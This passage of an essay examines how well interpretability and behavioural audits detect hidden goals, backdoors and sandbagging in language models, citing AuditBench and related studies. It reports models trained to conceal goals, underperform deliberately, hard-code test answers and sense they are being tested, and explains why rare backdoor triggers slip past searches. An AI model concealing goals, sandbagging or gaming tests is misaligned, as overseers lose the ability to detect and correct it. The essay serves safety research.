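Such behaviour may not come from a separate part of the network that a search could find and label. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) investigated a case where a model helped an employee covertly bypass safety review and legal oversight, and traced this to a line in the model's instructions that told it to be "direct, honest, and bold". A search might label every part of such a model correctly and still give no warning, because the harm comes from an ordinary response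 to an instruction with unintended effects.

A hidden goal or a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger) would be a more natural target for a search. We know networks can contain both because researchers have put them there.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers can measure how well audits work by training a model to misbehave and having someone else find out what it does wrong. They call the trained model a "model organism."

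In 2025, Marks and colleagues built a language model with a hidden goal. It tries to please reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this model. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favoring chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why.

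*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people investigated the original model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden goal. People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They gave versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two kinds of training to stop the models confessing, which produced 56 models.

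Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for every combination of model and tool. In each audit, the agent could chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It submitted ten guesses at the end, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
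| Forcing the first words of the answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second language model wrote a wide range of prompts. Without that help, the same three techniques did no better than chatting. Steering towards honesty worsened the results because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued these false confessions.

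White-box tools, which read or change a model's activations, helped on the easiest models. These had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. Five white-box tools averaged 46.9% on these models, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. With the stronger training against confession, the white-box tools scored 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower than chat. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

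Sometimes the agent had the right evidence and still missed the behaviour. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and did not reach the right explanation.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. They trained it on about 600 models with known behaviours, then attached it to the AuditBench models. The agent succeeded in 59% of audits with the add-on, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool. Sheshadri and colleagues now report 58.0% for their own best tool, so the lead may be only about one point. *WaXup* (2026) improved the training of a similar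 add-on and tested it on smaller AuditBench models. Those models described their own hidden behaviour 4.7 percentage points more often, a relative gain of 31%, which implies a rise from roughly 15% to 20%.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform deliberately on tests, and a team of auditors tried to identify them. The auditors misclassified most of the models. They failed to expose the sandbagging by reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations, correctly flagged one model but also raised false alarms.

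### Planted behaviours may be the wrong test

Finding a planted behaviour may be easier than finding one that arose naturally. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless behaviours in small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the models showed a given behaviour about equally often. They then tried several white-box tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

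The oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time on average in models trained directly. The rate was 16.3% when a second model learned the behaviour by imitating the first one's answers, and 10.8% when Szablewski and colleagues worked it into a stage of the model's ordinary training, which is closer to how a real fault might arise. The oracles' success therefore depended heavily on how the behaviour got into the model, even when the behaviour was equally visible.

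Introspection adapters show a similar drop. Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviours, which the models described in 22% and 26% of answers when the behaviour was added after the adapter was trained. The rates were 8% and 10% when the behaviour was already in the model used to train the adapter. A fault that a company's model picked up in its main training would be more like the second case.

Karvonen and colleagues tested natural behaviours directly with CHIVE, a program that runs a model on many prompts, most of them from real users, picks out unexpected answers, and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma gave the wrong range for a line of code that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 answers. After the program renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

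A second model then received a conversation and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. It could use sparse autoencoders, activation oracles or natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences. None of these tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The result held for two target models and for predictor models from three companies.

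Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour stands out because it puts concepts in the activations that appear nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out. The tools' output typically included both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. The natural language autoencoders connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Sparse autoencoders may be unable to express the true explanation, because a list of active features can't show that one thing caused another.

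This experiment is limited evidence about missed mechanisms because the predictor already knew which behaviour to explain. It also barred the predictor from intervening on the network, which would have been close to running the edit.

Planted behaviours can also make the tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, point out that narrow training often damages a model. The logit lens, which reads a middle layer as if it were the output, worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76 among 19 of the models in Szablewski and colleagues' collection). A success rate on planted behaviours could therefore be too high or too low for real ones, though the tests on distilled models and natural behaviours both suggest it is too high.

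### Rare triggers

Even a perfect search can choose a harmless concept over a dangerous trigger. Suppose a neuron fires at 5,000 locations in the probing dataset, and its current description covers 2,000 of them, plus 1,000 locations where the neuron doesn't fire. The neuron also responds to a rare, dangerous trigger. Adding that trigger to the description would cover 50 more firing locations with no errors, while adding a harmless concept would cover 500 more with 500 errors.

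| Description | Firing locations covered | Other locations covered | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000/6,000 = 0.333 |
| Current OR trigger | 2,050 | 1,000 | 2,050/6,000 = 0.342 |
| Current OR harmless concept | 2,500 | 1,500 | 2,500/6,500 = 0.385 |
| Current OR harmless concept OR trigger | 2,550 | 1,500 | 2,550/6,500 = 0.392 |

With room for one more concept, an exact search picks the harmless one. A longer search would not help, because the search already considers the trigger and scores it lower. The harmless concept could be less common and still win. Even a concept that is wrong half the time beats the trigger once it explains 76 firing locations that the existing concepts don't.

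Allowing a longer description helps only if no other concept raises the IoU more than the trigger does. After the harmless concept, adding the trigger would raise the IoU to 0.392, but adding another concept with 100 new firing locations and 100 errors would raise it to 0.394, so the search would omit the trigger again.

If a trigger is absent from the probing dataset, adding it to the description changes neither the intersection nor the union, so the IoU stays at 0.333. Anyone who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that no public dataset contains.

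If a trigger appears in the data, inspecting the firing locations that the description leaves unexplained can help find it with little effort. After the search adds the harmless concept, 2,500 firing locations remain unexplained, and 50 of them, or 2%, come from the trigger. A random sample of 100 unexplained locations has an 87% chance of including at least one that comes from the trigger ($1-0.98^{100}$), although a reviewer would still have to recognise it. Searching the strongest activations separately, as La Rosa and colleagues do, would also help if the trigger makes the neuron fire unusually strongly.

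### Is it danger or rarity that hides a mechanism?

The trigger in this example is missed because it is rare, and an equally rare harmless concept would be missed for the same reason. The premise about dangerous mechanisms therefore depends on whether they tend to be rarer, or better hidden, than other mechanisms.

For the *Pando* benchmark, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted the same kinds of decision rule in models that choose cars, choose films or decide whether to violate a safety policy. In this rough comparison, they saw no significant qualitative differences between the settings, so a rule about violating a policy was apparently no harder to recover than a rule about choosing a car.

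How often a behaviour appears seems to matter. The AuditBench agent reliably found flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion just by chatting with the models, because they did these things in ordinary answers. It rarely found a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Concealment matters too, since average success fell from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest. A backdoor is designed to appear rarely and stay hidden, and a model that was deceiving its developers would have a reason to conceal its goal. It is plausible that missed explanations create safety blind spots for these dangers, but less plausible for a harmful habit that shows up every day.

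The model with the hidden goal of pleasing reward models gives some direct evidence. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter got a version of this model to report 16 of the 52 biases, but never the goal behind them. A sparse autoencoder can also lack the concept an auditor needs. The one Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used, which was trained on general text, had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. They cite earlier work in which auditing agents succeeded when the autoencoder's training data included the documents about the Oxford study and failed when it didn't.

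Their own tool, a natural language autoencoder, did better. It has one part that describes an activation in words and another that rebuilds the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Agents with this tool could identify the hidden goal without access to the training data, even though the tool's own training text never mentioned the study. However, both parts started as copies of the model under investigation, so the information was already in their weights. The choice of layer also mattered. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the tool on a later layer, the descriptions mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

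Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the planted documents, did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with the full data assumed that the fault came from the later stages of training and spent most of their effort there.

### What a clean search is worth

Suppose that before a search there is a probability $p$ that a model contains a certain dangerous mechanism. The search has recall $r$ and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability that the mechanism is there anyway is

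$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)}.$$

With $p=10\%$, the results are:

| Recall | Chance that the mechanism remains after a clean search |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99.1% | 0.1% |

A clean result at 60% recall justifies some reassurance because it cuts the risk by more than half, but at 20% recall it reduces the risk very little. Neither result proves safety, and it is a mistake to assume that recall is high when it is unknown.

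False alarms further reduce the value of a clean result. Suppose a search with 60% recall also raises the alarm on half of all harmless models. A clean result then leaves a risk of 8.2%, the same as a search with 20% recall and no false alarms. We can't estimate the false-alarm rate from AuditBench, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent always submits ten guesses. It would therefore be a mistake to put the 58% success rate into the formula as the recall.

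Developers write about clean results with some care. Karvonen and colleagues looked at the system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5. In them, Anthropic used interpretability on questions that no other method could check, and presented most examples with warnings about how far to trust the tools. Outsiders also examine some safety claims. For example, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. Even so, regulators, customers or executives under pressure to launch may still read too much into a clean result.

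Missed explanations would matter more if interpretability took on the role some people hope for. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests that looking inside models might make it possible to block every jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) and to use AI where a few mistakes could be very harmful. For either purpose, a search that found no problems would be reliable only if its recall were close to 100%.

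### Would other checks catch what a search missed?

There is evidence that a developer who misses a behaviour in a network's activations could still catch it by testing what the model does. In AuditBench, the agent found over a third of the behaviours by chatting with the models, and its best results came from better prompts. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations at once and found seven of ten planted behaviours.

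Questioning a model works less well when it gives false answers about itself. Zhong and colleagues built *Pando* to measure this. They trained 720 small models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule about one to four of ten facts, such as a car's colour. Some models learned to explain the true rule, some to explain a false one, and some to give no explanation. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, plus one kind of extra evidence, and had to predict the rest. The table shows how often it was right.

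| Extra evidence | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model explained itself truthfully, its explanation was the best evidence. A false explanation left the auditor slightly worse off than no extra evidence. For models that gave a false explanation or none, the most useful evidence came from relevance patching, a gradient-based method that estimates how much each fact contributed to the decision. Zhong and colleagues found that gradient methods track which facts affect the decision, while most of the other tools mainly detect which facts are present.

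The gains were still small. For rules about four facts, relevance patching scored only 60.8% on models that gave no explanation, while always guessing the more common answer could score up to 60%. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI research agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the auditor, which raised its score by only another one or two points. Some of the weak results may come from the models. When Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained 80 of them more gently, the logit lens improved most on those that recovered the most general ability.

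Questioning may also reveal less about real models than about the model organisms in the audits. A commenter on a post by Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues that companies work much harder than researchers to make a model sound friendly. A real model's internals may therefore be more informative relative to its answers than a model organism's are.

Another weakness of behavioural tests is that a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to look for this suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the model could have blackmailed an engineer but did not. Its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the autoencoder's description of the model's activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

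In ten of 16 evaluations, the tool found signs that the model suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model never voiced any suspicion. For comparison, the tool flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions. Nobody can check what the model believed, but the signs became more common when the researchers pushed its activations towards awareness of testing, and tended to become less common when they made the tests more realistic. The tool also missed cases on the blackmail test, where it detected suspicion less often overall than the model stated it, probably because it sampled only 50 words or word fragments from each long answer.

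Interpretability can therefore expose a weakness in the behavioural checks that would otherwise back it up. The sandbagging contest shows that both can fail on the same models.

### Can interpretability rule out deception?

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that this reasoning holds interpretability to a lower standard than behavioural tests. Researchers can find evidence for a particular mechanism, but to show that a model contains no deception, they would have to know that they hadn't missed any. He asks whether understanding 90% of a model would be enough, or 99%, or 99.99%.

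The calculation supports him. A search that finds nothing lowers the estimated risk from 10% to 0.1% only if its recall is at least 99.1%. None of the audits comes near that, even on behaviours that may be unusually easy to find.

One commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could avoid the problem by running only that part and leaving out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations account for no more than 20–50% of even the small parts of a model that researchers try to explain. According to a further reply, sparse autoencoders could carry unexplained information in the exact strengths of their features, so researchers might run a deceptive mechanism while believing they had removed it. The proposal would work only with a much stricter standard for what counts as understood, and nobody knows how to meet that standard.

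Nanda still wants interpretability as one of several imperfect checks, because its errors can differ from those of other methods. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that simple probes had won him over because they work. Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team has since given up on understanding models completely and now chooses tasks that it can test on current models and connect to a specific safety goal. He is less sure what would happen if large numbers of AI researchers took up the work, since they could, for example, inspect every feature in a dictionary.

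The value of a second imperfect check depends on whether it misses the same things as the first. Suppose two searches each have 60% recall and no false alarms. One clean result reduces a 10% risk to 4.3%. A second clean result reduces it further to 1.7% if the searches' misses are independent, but leaves it at 4.3% if they miss exactly the same mechanisms. If the second search had only 20% recall but its misses were independent of the first's, a clean result would still reduce the risk from 4.3% to 3.4%.

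AuditBench suggests that different tools have partly different blind spots. On one group of models, the agent found opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. No white-box tool helped it find the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers, but having the model write the user's messages exposed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, because the imaginary users kept saying they worked at Anthropic. With summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool, the agent detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17. But it detected a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 37, down from 60, because it relied on the summaries and explored less for itself. Running the checks separately and pooling their findings would avoid that loss.
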